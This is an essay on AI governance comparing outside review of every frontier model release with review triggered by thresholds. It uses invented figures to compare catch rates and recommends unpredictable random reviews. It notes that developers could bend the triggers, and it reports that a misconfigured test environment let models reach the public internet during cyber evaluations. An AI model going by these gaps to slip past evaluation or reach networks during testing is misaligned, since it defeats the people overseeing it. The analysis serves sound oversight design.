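Outsiders can review every major release, or only models that meet a trigger, such as a score near a threshold, a large jump in ability, a new tool or a new kind of safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum leans towards the second policy. It says a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough for models far from a threshold, while models near one might also benefit from tests that outsiders design. The Forum's members are developers, who would bear much of the cost of more frequent reviews, but specialists are scarce, and that is a good reason not to spend their time on minor updates.

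The better policy depends largely on how often the triggers miss a dangerous model. Suppose developers release 20 major models in a year, four of which have a dangerous new ability, and specialists have 4,000 hours to review them. If they review every model, each gets 200 hours. If six models meet a trigger, each of those gets about 667 hours. Assume that the short review recognises a dangerous model 60 per cent of the time and the long one 90 per cent of the time:

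| Policy | Dangerous models reviewed | Chance of recognising each | Expected number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every release | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Triggers catch three of the four | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| Triggers catch two of the four | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

With these invented figures, waiting for triggers is better only if the triggers catch more than two-thirds of dangerous models. The real share is hard to measure because specialists don't review the models that meet no trigger, so they miss dangers that a review might reveal.

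The developer also usually chooses the triggers, runs the cheap tests and interprets the results. A company in a hurry could decide that a new tool isn't important or that a score isn't close enough to the threshold. Publishing the triggers in advance or letting an outside body demand a review would make this harder.

Reviewing every release leaves less room for such decisions, and specialists who see each model in turn can compare it with the last. But a fixed requirement can become a formality, especially if the same tired panel gets three days with each of a dozen similar models. Reviewing every release also puts more copies of powerful models in outside test environments, which can be faulty. OpenAI has disclosed that a misconfigured environment let its models reach the public internet during outside cyber evaluations.

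It seems best to have outside specialists review every model that advances the frontier, every powerful open-weight model, and any other model that meets a published trigger. They would also review a few of the remaining models, chosen at random so that developers couldn't predict which releases would be examined. Three clean random reviews a year would provide little evidence about the models nobody checked, but one dangerous finding would show that the triggers had failed.

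The choice between the two main policies currently makes little difference for leading models in biology, which are already near or past the thresholds and would trigger a review anyway. It matters more for smaller developers and for models just behind the frontier. Models that the EU's Code of Practice excuses from outside evaluation based on the developer's own comparison are good candidates for random review.
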